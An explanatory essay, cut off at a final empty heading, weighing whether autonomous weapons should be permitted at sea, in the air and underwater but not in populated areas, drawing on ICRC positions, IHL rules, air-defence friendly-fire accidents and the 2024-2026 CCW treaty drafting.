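# Should autonomous weapons be allowed at sea, in the air and underwater but not in populated areas?

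## What would it mean to limit autonomous weapons by where they are used?

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed, sound or radar emissions, and it strikes when the readings match a target profile, a generalised pattern that represents a type of target. The definition covers both crude and advanced technology, including a mine that explodes when a hull passes and a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar.

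Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. Some proposals would ban particular types of weapon. Others would set context limits, which restrict where, when, for how long or in what surroundings an autonomous weapon may operate. The simplest context limit is by domain, allowing the weapons at sea, in the air and underwater but not in towns and cities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that assists victims of war and promotes the law of armed conflict, is the best-known advocate of limits on place. Its proposal, however, depends on whether civilians are present rather than on domain, and it also includes other limits and outright bans.

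Few dispute the core of the definition. The US Department of Defense and the ICRC word it almost identically, according to *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law. Article 36 (2024), a British advocacy group, welcomed very similar wording in a July 2024 draft from the CCW's expert group. The definition excludes a missile that homes in on a ship an officer has picked, because a person chose the target. It also excludes software that recommends targets for a person to decide on.

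### Judging every possible strike in advance

An officer who fires a guided missile at a warship knows which ship it should hit, and roughly when and where. With an autonomous weapon, the officer knows the target profile, the area and the period of operation, but cannot know which object will match the profile, when it will do so, or who will be near it. The weapon may explode hours or weeks after the officer activates it.

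This is a legal problem because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, requires judgements about particular attacks. The rule of distinction permits attacks on combatants and military objectives but not on civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions says attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These duties fall on people, however capable the weapon is.

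The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and updated in December 2025, gives the fullest answer to how a user can meet their legal duties towards a target nobody has yet identified. Before switching the weapon on, the user must make sure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for every reasonably foreseeable change. No commander can do that for an unlimited set of possibilities. The ICRC concludes that the assessment is feasible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. The legal case for limiting the context of use is that it reduces the possible events to a number that a person can assess.

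The case depends on treating activation as the start of the attack, but some lawyers say the attack starts when the weapon detects or selects a target. The ICRC prefers activation because it is the last moment when a human is certain to be able to make the assessment. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also favours activation, but for a different reason. It argues that from activation onwards, anything in the area that fits the profile is already in danger, whether or not the sensors have found it.

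Distinction also explains why warships and radars come up so often in this debate. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. A hotel becomes one while troops sleep there and stops being one when they leave. A warship, tank or military radar is a military objective by nature, which is unlikely to change between a weapon's activation and its strike. Sensors can also distinguish such objects from civilian ones more easily. In the ICRC's example, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set to the signature of a type of enemy submarine, but civilians fleeing in utility trucks could easily trigger a weapon set to similar trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over.

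Proportionality is harder to settle in advance, even for a warship, because the civilian harm depends on who is nearby when the weapon fires, and the military advantage depends on how the fighting stands by then. A user who expects several strikes cannot simply add their advantages together. The ICRC accepts combining them where the strikes belong to one finite operation, such as a set of loitering weapons sent against radars to break a single air-defence system. Otherwise the user must justify each strike separately. An empty stretch of water helps because it brings the likely civilian harm close to zero, whatever the weapon finds.

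Some experts expect better technology to remove much of the difficulty. At the June 2019 workshop behind their study, Boulanin and colleagues found that some participants saw the quality of the technology as the only limit on autonomy, while others held that IHL requires human judgement in context however sophisticated the weapon is. Some also claim that autonomous weapons will comply with the law better than people do. The ICRC (2021), in the background paper to its formal position, replies that this is the wrong comparison because a human uses the weapon in either case, and a human who has not chosen the specific target knows less about what will happen. That is a fair point about knowledge, but it doesn't show which practice kills fewer civilians. A weapon with a good sensor close to its target might do better than a distant operator with a poor video link, and the ICRC offers no error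 counts that would rule this out.

### What the ICRC proposes

From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree limits but left open whether these should be binding. On 12 May 2021 it came out for new, legally binding rules. Its position starts with two prohibitions, which would apply in every place:

- unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained"
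- anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those "designed or used to apply force against persons".

The reasons for the ban on anti-personnel weapons are partly ethical, because such a weapon reduces a human life to sensor data. They are also partly legal, because a soldier who is wounded or surrenders gains protection within seconds, and soldiers can surrender in too many ways for a target profile to cover.

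Autonomous weapons that are not prohibited would be subject to a combination of four kinds of limit. The later position paper keeps this structure and makes most of the wording stricter.

| Limit on | ICRC, May 2021 | ICRC, October 2025, updated December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limits on type, such as allowing only military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature |
| Duration, area and scale | Limits on all three, partly so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack | Limits on all three, including the number of engagements |
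| Situations of use | Limits such as allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
| Human supervision | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | The same, to the maximum extent feasible; otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

In 2021 the ICRC gave the absence of civilians as an example of a limit that states might adopt, but its later paper makes this the limit. The ICRC also now deals openly with weapons that nobody can watch continuously, a concession that matters most where communication is poor, as it is underwater. Self-destruction is a weaker safeguard than a supervisor because it ends the danger at a set time but doesn't prevent mistakes before then.

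"Situation of use" is the ICRC's term for the surroundings in which a weapon operates, above all whether civilians or civilian objects are present. The limit on area is separate because it concerns size, which doesn't determine whether civilians are present. Even a small area can include a market square. The ICRC's example of a manageable situation is "the high seas far from shipping lanes or fishing areas". Manageable situations also include places from which a force can effectively and legitimately exclude civilians, such as a fenced military compound or an air exclusion zone. In a city or town, by contrast, a bus might match a profile meant for a personnel carrier, and bystanders may be close to whatever the weapon hits.

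So a good deal of the sea fails the ICRC's test, and some land passes it. Even in an area that passes, such as empty ocean, a weapon set to fire at people in small boats would remain prohibited, as would a swarm whose behaviour its user could not predict.

The ban on anti-personnel weapons would not cover a weapon that targets destroyers, because a destroyer is an object, even though the weapon may kill hundreds of sailors. The ICRC acknowledges that its ethical concerns extend to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, but holds that they are most acute when people are the direct target. The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is hard to defend for anyone who objects on principle to a machine triggering a death. It makes more sense to someone whose main worry is mistaken identity, because a destroyer's military character is stable, unlike a person's legal status.

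The limits would also reduce the military benefits of these weapons. According to the ICRC, proponents value faster targeting, closing an area to the enemy without posting soldiers there, attacking when communications are down, and fielding large numbers of unmanned craft with few staff. But closing an area usually requires leaving the weapon on for a long time, and no supervisor can intervene when communications are down. A state that accepted every limit would keep some of the gain in speed but lose much of the other military benefit.

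No state has to accept these limits yet. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) was still asking CCW members to include the ban on targeting people and the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the members could not agree in November on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

### Three types of control

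The 2020 study gives more detail on the thinking behind the ICRC's combination of limits. At the workshop, experts worked through fictional but realistic scenarios on land, in the air, on the sea and underwater, varying who was present, the type of target and how the weapon's technology worked. No single combination of measures fitted every scenario. Boulanin and colleagues sorted the measures into three types.

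Controls on the weapon's parameters limit what it may strike, how far it may move, how long it stays active and how much damage it can do. They include fail-safes that shut the weapon down if it leaves its area or malfunctions. With controls on the environment, the user picks a place without civilians or keeps civilians out while the weapon is in use. With controls through human–machine interaction, a person supervises the weapon and can veto a strike or switch it off.

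At sea and in the air, controlling the environment means declaring an exclusion zone, warning civilian ships and aircraft by radio to stay out, and enforcing it. On land it means using fences, signs or voice warnings. These measures leave the weapon unchanged, but they reduce the number of protected people and objects that could match its target profile or be caught in the blast, and they keep the commander's assumptions true for longer. They also depend on people noticing and obeying the warnings. Signs and fences around minefields protected civilians so poorly that many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A fishing boat that enters the zone despite the warning is still a civilian object, and the weapon's user must still apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

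According to the study, how far a user can rely on such measures depends on how predictable the place is, how well the user can observe it, how well the user can control who is in it, and whether an adversary can interfere. Remote ocean may be more predictable than a town, but a fenced compound is far easier to observe and control. Control has to cover some combatants as well as civilians, because combatants who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight become protected from attack.

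No single type of control is enough, because each can fail. A radar signature can stay the same while the legal status of the object behind it changes, and an empty area can fill up. Supervisors get bored, trust a system too much when it is usually right, and ignore it when it often raises false alarms. An adversary can also jam the supervisor's link to the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues therefore treat the controls as partial substitutes, so that tightening one can partly make up for weakness in another. If missiles arrive too fast for a person to judge each one, the user needs tighter control over parameters and surroundings. If jamming is likely, the weapon needs restricted targets and a fail-safe.

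Supervision also requires many people. The study cites a staffing formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke: one person per vehicle, one per payload, and a safety officer. By that count, one craft with one payload needs three people and ten such craft need 21, which conflicts with the hope of running swarms with a small staff. Supervision also fails if a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's choices, because the weapon is then in effect autonomous, even if it is nominally remote-controlled. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, suggests in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that the weapons may have to run at human speed for control to be real, which would remove one of their main attractions.

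The study says in one passage that every foreseeable scenario requires all three types of control, but in another that only most do. It also accepts that a weapon used only against objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if its parameters and environment give the user enough certainty. A weapon in remote ocean is the obvious candidate for that exception, but whether it qualifies depends partly on how much certainty an empty place can provide.

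### A worked example

The arithmetic here is illustrative: its inputs are round numbers and describe no real weapon or stretch of sea. Suppose a navy confines an autonomous weapon to a circle of radius R for a time T, and civilian vessels move through the area in random directions at speed v. The expected number of vessels exposed to the weapon is

density × (πR² + 2RvT)

The term πR² is the area of the circle and accounts for vessels already inside when the weapon is switched on. The term 2RvT accounts for vessels that enter later. On any one heading, these ships start in a strip as wide as the circle (2R) and as long as the distance a ship covers in time T (vT).

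In this example, R is 20 km, v is 25 km/h and there is one ship per 1,000 km². The circle then covers about 1,257 km², and the strip adds 1,000 km² every hour. The example also assumes that 0.1% of exposed civilian ships match the target profile by mistake and that the weapon fires on each match.

| Traffic | Time active | Ships exposed | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ship per 1,000 km² | 1 hour | about 2 | 0.002 |
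| 1 ship per 1,000 km² | 30 days | about 720 | 0.7 |
| 1 ship per 10 km² | 1 hour | about 226 | 0.2 |
| 1 ship per 10 km² | 30 days | about 72,000 | 72 |

In the sparse water, one-hour deployments lead to roughly one wrongful strike per 440 deployments. In a month-long deployment, at least one wrongful strike is about as likely as not. If the density is a hundred times higher, the expected number of wrongful strikes is also a hundred times higher.

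The length of a deployment matters as much as its location. Thirty days in the sparse water exposes about three times as many ships as one hour in water a hundred times busier, and the sparse deployment overtakes the busy one after a little more than nine days. A rule that permitted use in remote ocean without a time limit would allow the more dangerous of the two. After about an hour and a quarter, most of the exposed ships are ones that entered the area after the deployment began, so over a long deployment, halving the radius cuts the area by three quarters but only halves the exposure.

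A time limit can also make no difference. A commander who switches the weapon off and straight back on every hour for a month exposes the same 720 ships as leaving it on would. The limit helps if the commander checks the circle each time and waits if there is a freighter in it. A cap on the number of engagements limits the worst case. In the busy water, a weapon with two missiles could not make 72 wrongful strikes, but if no enemy appeared, it would on average have fired both at civilian ships within a day.

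The model leaves out a great deal. Ships keep to lanes and gather at ports and fishing grounds, so an average density understates the traffic there. Errors cluster because a ferry that matches the profile once will probably match it on the next crossing. The fixed 0.1% doesn't account for weather, or for an enemy who feeds the sensors false signals or hides among merchant ships. The model also excludes harm to civilian vessels close to a genuine target. Other omissions make it overstate the risk, since a supervisor may catch a false match in time and a working exclusion zone reduces traffic. If a zone turned away nine ships in ten, the expected number of wrongful strikes over the month would fall from 0.7 to about 0.07, provided the ships that still entered were no more likely to resemble a warship than those turned away.

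## Are the sea, the air and the underwater world safer places for autonomous weapons?

The case for allowing autonomous weapons at sea, in the air and underwater is that few civilians are usually there and few of them match a target profile. Open ocean has few vessels and none of the buildings, trees and parked vehicles that clutter a sensor's view on land. Military objects are also easier to pick out, because no civilian craft flies just above the water at the speed of an anti-ship missile and very little civilian traffic travels underwater.

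The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to the signature of an enemy submarine, which might combine its sonar profile, shape and direction of travel. Even in this case, which is about as favourable to autonomous weapons as any, the signature identifies a type of submarine, not its owner. Russia, China, India and Iran all operate Kilo-class submarines, so a weapon set to that class could sink one belonging to a neutral country.

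Navies also want autonomy because people can be too slow. A missile flying a few metres above the waves stays below the horizon until it is roughly 25 km from a ship's radar. It then arrives in about 80 seconds at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, or in about 30 seconds at 850 metres per second. If several arrive together, a crew cannot judge each one in turn. Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* quotes John Murray, a US general, doubting in January 2021 that any human could keep up with a drone swarm, although Murray was discussing non-lethal decisions.

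Communication is difficult underwater. Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, and sound travels only about 1.5 km per second, so sending a question to a craft 15 km away and getting an answer would take about 20 seconds. The link would also carry little data and might reveal the craft's position. Speed and poor communications explain why a navy would want an autonomous weapon, but they don't make the weapon less likely to hit the wrong target.

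### What Schmitt, Thurnher and Scharre endorse

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, opposed a general ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if a force could never use it without placing civilians at excessive risk. Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles passed that test in 1991 because Iraq could have fired them at troops in open desert, although firing them at cities was illegal. By the same reasoning, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian would be lawful in some places. Their examples are an attack on tanks in remote desert and use from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes.

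One of those examples is on land, and both depend on the absence of civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher were showing that such a weapon would be lawful in some places, which is a much weaker claim than that the sea is generally safe for it.

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, also gives only qualified support. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) judged that militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles where no civilians were present, "such as undersea", but only in limited situations and with enough restriction in time and space. He starts from that assumption, then sets the law aside and examines what happens when such a weapon fails.

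Scharre argues that the risk depends on how much damage an autonomous weapon can do before a person corrects it. That depends on its warhead, ammunition, range and speed, how long a person takes to intervene, and how many identical weapons are operating. He argues that people tend to make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a weapon has the same software flaw, so a whole fleet could fail together. An ocean empty of civilians does little to reduce that risk for the navy using the weapons, because its own ships are there.

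### How supervised defences work

The Phalanx is the standard example of an autonomous weapon that few people object to. It is a radar-guided, six-barrelled 20 mm gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. According to the US Navy, the gun performs five functions in sequence.

1. Detect: a search radar sweeps the surroundings and the computer picks out moving objects.
2. Evaluate: the computer discards anything that is moving away, cannot reach the ship on its course, or falls outside set limits on speed. It does not check whether the object is friendly.
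3. Track: a second radar follows the remaining threat while the computer works out where to aim.
4. Fire: in automatic mode the gun opens fire once the target is in range. In manual mode it waits for an operator.
5. Assess: the radar follows both the target and the outgoing bullets, corrects the aim, and returns to searching once the threat has gone.

The captain decides whether to allow the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, and an operator at a control panel can order the gun to hold fire. But the gun's effective range is about 1.5 km, which a missile at 300 metres per second crosses in five seconds. The important human judgement therefore comes earlier, when the crew checks for friendly aircraft and ships nearby and decides whether to switch to automatic. Keeping the gun off also puts the crew at risk. When two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark on 17 May 1987, killing 37 sailors, its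 Phalanx was on standby.

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, links powerful radars to long-range missiles and covers a large area. Patriot is a land-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Scharre explains in *Army of None* that crews choose which threats such systems should engage, sometimes with different rules for different directions, angles and speeds. A Patriot battery in manual mode fires only if a person approves, while one in auto-fire mode fires unless a person stops it. Crews can set one mode for ballistic missiles and another for other threats. At least thirty countries have supervised defences of some kind.

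US policy treats these defences differently from most other lethal autonomous weapons, which need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, exempted supervised autonomous weapons used for local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons did not select humans as targets. A revision in January 2023 kept this exemption and extended similar treatment to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The exemption depends on whether a weapon is defensive, whether it is supervised and what it targets, not on whether it operates at sea or in the air, so a weapon that roamed the ocean looking for ships would need senior approval even in a remote area.

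### What the accident record shows

Each of these defences has hit something its crew did not intend to hit. The table separates technical failures from human ones.

| Event | Deaths | Technical failure | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shoots down Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988 | 290 | None in the radar data | Crew misreported the aircraft's movement and identity |
| USS El Paso's Phalanx hits USS Iwo Jima in an exercise, 10 October 1989 | 1 | Gun re-engaged a target drone that was already falling | Friendly ship left in the line of fire |
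| USS Jarrett's Phalanx hits USS Missouri, 25 February 1991 | 0 | Gun fired at decoy material released by Missouri | Automatic mode in use near a friendly ship |
| Japanese destroyer Yūgiri's Phalanx downs a US A-6 towing a target, 4 June 1996 | 0 | Gun hit the aircraft instead of the towed target | Officer gave the order to fire too early |
| Patriot shoots down an RAF Tornado, 23 March 2003 local time | 2 | Wrong classification; failed identification equipment | Crew accepted the classification |
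| Patriot shoots down a US Navy F/A-18C, 2 April 2003 | 1 | False missile track | Crew readied launchers with auto-fire on |

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, replayed the ship's recorded data and found that Aegis had shown an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Operators told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and some believed it was an F-14 fighter. The inquiry pointed to stress and to crew members unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. This is good evidence for automation, because a strict rule applied to the recorded data might have spared the airliner. But the airliner was carrying 290 civilians over a naval battle, so the case does not support the claim that the sea is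 free of civilians.

The Tornado case is harder to assign to one side. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait when the battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the inquiry blamed no single cause. The aircraft's identification transponder had failed, although FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had appeared to the aircrew to be working.

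US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). According to FlightGlobal, the British report also identified Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine, rules of engagement and training as key factors. Classification criteria are a form of target profile, so part of the problem was that a friendly aircraft could match the profile. Scharre writes that even a working transponder would not have helped, because nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's computers.

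A person approved the shot at the Tornado. The battery lacked the equipment to share radar data with its parent unit, and its crew had seconds to decide. Army researchers later described a culture of "trusting the system without question". Human supervision failed in the way critics of autonomous weapons fear, even though the system was in manual mode.

The Army then required manual approval for shots at anti-radiation missiles and kept launchers on standby, but it left the system on auto-fire against ballistic missiles. On 2 April a battery's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference from another Patriot radar. The commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system automatically fired two missiles. With no ballistic missile to hit, they homed in on a nearby F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The new precautions addressed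 the previous failure, but this accident happened in a different way.

How bad this record is depends on whether errors are counted per engagement or per sighting of a friendly aircraft. Scharre reports that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 18%, were friendly-fire shootdowns. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some sixty batteries, and a Pentagon advisory board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. With that many possible sightings, even a tiny error rate leads to deaths. Patriot also successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at coalition forces.

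Almost all of the 294 deaths in the table followed a human decision to fire at the object that was hit. This doesn't show that automatic operation is safer, because the record doesn't include how many hours each system spent in each mode. It does show that human approval is a weak safeguard when the person relies on the same information as the machine. The problem persists. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members survived.

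### From shooting down missiles to hunting ships

According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or excluded. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. This practice is a good precedent for a narrow rule, but not for allowing weapons that travel long distances to find a ship.

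The Phalanx is relatively safe, but this has little to do with being at sea. It fires only at objects approaching its own ship within set speed limits, which excludes freighters and fishing boats. Its range is short, and its crew is on board. A weapon that seeks out ships has none of these protections, and it can't use speed to tell warships from merchant ships because they move at similar speeds. The need to react quickly is also a much weaker argument for autonomy in attack. A crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, whereas a commander planning to attack a ship can often wait for better information.

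The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, in US service from 1982 to 1994, could fly beyond the range of the launching ship's sensors, so the crew relied on a report from an aircraft or helicopter. Because the target kept moving after launch, the missile flew a search pattern to find it. If the latest report was half an hour old when the missile arrived, a ship sailing at 30 knots could be up to 28 km from its reported position, giving a search area of about 2,400 km². With one merchant ship per 1,000 km², two or three would be inside that area. If the report was an hour old, the area would be four times as large.

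The missile could not reliably tell a Soviet warship from a merchant vessel. Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on it, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". Commanders might have accepted the risk in all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but were unlikely to in a smaller conflict. They also feared wasting an expensive missile on empty water. The Navy never fired it in combat, so its lack of accidents doesn't show whether it was safe. McGrath wanted any future missile to have a data link so that the crew could update or redirect it in flight.

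The CAPTOR mine came closer to the ideal case. The US Navy moored it to the seabed, where it released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. An ordinary mine threatens a ship that passes over it, but CAPTOR, with a published range of 8,000 yards, could reach targets across about 168 km² of sea. It could not roam, and few submarines were civilian. Its weakness was that a mine may lie active for long periods with nobody watching. The Navy has retired CAPTOR too, and Scharre lists the Russian PMK-2 as the only similar mine still in service.

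Autonomous weapons that fly can still strike targets on the ground. Israel's Harpy, a drone that crashes into enemy radars on the ground, can search for two and a half hours and cover up to 500 km. A comparable American missile, the HARM, flies for about four and a half minutes and is useful only against a radar that the crew already suspects is there. Scharre notes that the Harpy's user decides that destroying radars across a wide area is justified, without being able to consider whether a particular one stands among houses. A rule permitting autonomous weapons "in the air" would have to specify whether the weapon or the target must be in the air.

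Better sensors could narrow this gap. Schmitt and Thurnher point to ones that measure an object's size, shape, speed and propulsion and intercept its communications. These would help most against large warships in clear conditions and less against an enemy who imitates merchant traffic. They would not restore the contact with the weapon that McGrath wanted.

### Civilians, crews and escalation

Merchant ships, fishing boats and airliners use the same spaces as navies and air forces. Supporters usually reply that a user can choose empty areas, warn civilians away and program the weapon to avoid anything that broadcasts a civilian identity. But the Tornado case shows that silence is not a reliable sign of hostility. Many small fishing boats carry no identification transponder, and crews in war zones sometimes switch theirs off.

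Belligerents also attack merchant ships on purpose. In November 2025 Ukrainian naval drones struck two tankers, the Kairos and the Virat, in the Black Sea off Turkey. A tanker can be a military objective only through its use or purpose, which a weapon cannot establish from a hull signature. Limiting autonomous weapons to warships would avoid this problem, but it would exclude targets that navies at war evidently want to hit.

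Delegates in Geneva have been examining such problems case by case. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a field manual from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research with scenarios set in the air, on land and at sea. The institute also held four scenario workshops for delegates between 31 August and 3 September 2026.

A rule against targeting people is harder to apply when the target has a crew. The best precedents don't settle this because they involve incoming missiles, which have nobody on board. Supporters reply that the law already allows attacks on an enemy warship with its crew inside, and that a torpedo has the same effect whether or not an officer picked the ship. This is a sound answer to the claim that such attacks are unlawful, but it doesn't address the objection in principle to autonomous weapons targeting people, which applies even when no civilians are nearby.

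Crews can also gain legal protection during an attack. The Second Geneva Convention protects shipwrecked sailors, and a warship may surrender by hauling down its flag, which a weapon that finds targets by engine noise would not detect. People in lifeboats are unlikely to match a profile meant for a destroyer, so the greater danger is a second strike on a ship that has surrendered or that its crew is abandoning. Limiting the weapon to one strike per activation would help, provided the user checked the ship before launching again. If several weapons were launched together, this limit would not prevent a second strike unless the weapons could communicate or a person could stop them.

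Autonomous weapons might also start or widen a conflict. Scharre distinguishes single-use weapons, such as the Harpy, from drones that can return to base. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force. An armed drone can patrol during a crisis before anyone has made that decision, and if it selects its own targets, it may in effect determine whether hostilities begin. Better target recognition would not prevent this, because the drone could correctly identify an enemy warship and still attack when its government did not want to fight.

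Commanders could require human approval for every shot until war begins, which would remove much of this danger as long as communications kept working. There is also some evidence that restraint is easier when the losses are machines. After Iran shot down an uncrewed US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. A government would find it harder not to retaliate after a mistaken attack on a crewed warship. Naval stand-offs can take place far from civilians, so a rule that allowed autonomous weapons where civilians are absent would allow them in some of these stand-offs.

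## What have governments and campaigners made of limits on place and time?

Limits on place and time got further in the treaty talks than a ban on targeting people, but they never became binding, and the strictest of them disappeared from the draft in 2026. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a CCW body that adopted text only by consensus, worked on possible rules from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the rolling text and revised it as states commented.

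Governments broadly accepted a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest. Switzerland made this approach one of its tests for the draft of 3 September 2026, and the United States replied that the draft met it, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the final session. But governments differ on what each tier should contain. In 2023 the United States and several allies, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom, proposed draft articles whose prohibitions covered weapons that existing law already forbids, such as those designed to attack civilians. They treated limits on targets, area and duration as precautions that help a force comply with that law. The ICRC proposes new prohibitions, including one on weapons that target people.

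### What the December 2025 text contained

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, the UN's term) that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of complying with IHL. This would rule out very few weapons because, on Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning, a weapon that a force could lawfully use against tanks in a remote desert is capable of complying, however dangerous it would be in a town.

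Another prohibition does depend on the surroundings, because it forbids using a weapon when its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL in the circumstances". The same weapon might fail this test in a busy harbour but pass it in mid-ocean. This is the closest the text came to a firm limit based on context, but because it refers to IHL, it adds little to existing law.

The explicit limits come later, in a list of measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. Two of the five concern place or time:

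- Paragraph 7B covers limits on "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
- Paragraph 7E would confine weapons to a "defined perimeter" and to "military objects", to make civilian harm less likely.

A state would break no rule by ignoring a provision that says "should". The measures are also only examples, because the words "inter alia" ("among other things") come before the list, so a government could argue that it had ensured control in some other way.

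The wording of 7E is loose, since a perimeter can be any size and can enclose a city. It also uses the phrase "military objects", which is not the usual legal term. Read literally, the phrase would stop the weapons from targeting people, since soldiers aren't objects, but the drafters didn't turn that into a prohibition. The ICRC read it as limiting targets to military objectives by nature, such as warships and radars.

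The text does not distinguish the sea, the air or underwater areas from land, and it does not exclude towns and cities. The ICRC's own wording is much stricter, because it would allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A navy that wanted to use an autonomous anti-ship weapon in a crowded strait could satisfy 7E by drawing a box on a chart and setting the weapon to attack warships, but it would fail the ICRC's test as long as ferries and freighters used the strait.

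### What states cut in 2026

The chair issued a new rolling text on 5 June and a draft report on 7 July. The draft report kept four of the five measures, including the limits in 7B, but omitted 7E. It isn't clear who asked for the cut.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that removing the restriction to military objectives by nature seriously weakened the text. It proposed one sentence to restore the restriction and another to ban weapons that target people. Although the ICRC is the best-known advocate of limits on place, it proposed no new text on place for the final session, either to restore the perimeter or to confine the weapons to places without civilians. Its priority was to protect the rest of the draft as a basis for negotiations, and it may have judged that a stricter rule had no chance.

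During the session of 31 August to 4 September, the chair proposed a further cut to the wording, leaving out the number of engagements.

| Measure | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Chair's suggestions at the final session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Included | Included | Included |
| Limit on number of engagements | Included | Included | Removed |
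| Defined perimeter | Included | Removed | Removed |
| Military objects only | Included | Removed | Removed |

According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Denmark welcomed this deletion, while Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked the chair to reverse it. Norway accepted that the phrase "scale of the operation" already covered the number of engagements but wanted the text to be concrete. It argued that making a weapon stop after a set number of strikes until a person renews approval is a practical way to keep it within its commander's intentions, which is a good argument for keeping the cap.

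China proposed a much larger cut, keeping the types of targets but deleting scale, duration and geographical scope, arguing that different battles call for different ways of complying with the law. The ICRC had already pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or period. Such general wording seems unlikely to have prevented any lawful operation.

The United States proposed keeping the limits but tying them to the purpose of reducing civilian harm. Its version added the option of changing the time or location of an attack. This is sensible, since moving an attack away from a shipping lane may protect more people than shrinking the area it covers. But the United States also objected to requiring that users be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", arguing that IHL sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It preferred a duty to deactivate the weapon, where feasible, once it no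 longer served its military purpose. A weapon guarding a strait could serve that purpose for months, exposing more civilian ships the longer it stayed active.

States argued at greater length about whether the measures were obligations. Israel wanted to introduce the list of measures with "can include, where appropriate". Canada said the measures were not cumulative obligations, and Australia would not accept wording that required them in all circumstances. Belgium and Bangladesh wanted clear duties. Pakistan also preferred duties, but suggested that if the group could not make the list mandatory, it should at least not make it optional. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording because it made the list neither mandatory nor optional.

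On 3 September the chair circulated another draft. It dropped a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In den Bosch described one of the remaining measures, apparently the limits on targets, area and duration, as essentially the language of the group's 2023 report with some clarification. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, that report had already recommended limiting target types and the duration and scope of operations. These limits had therefore changed little in three years of drafting.

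### What the adopted report kept

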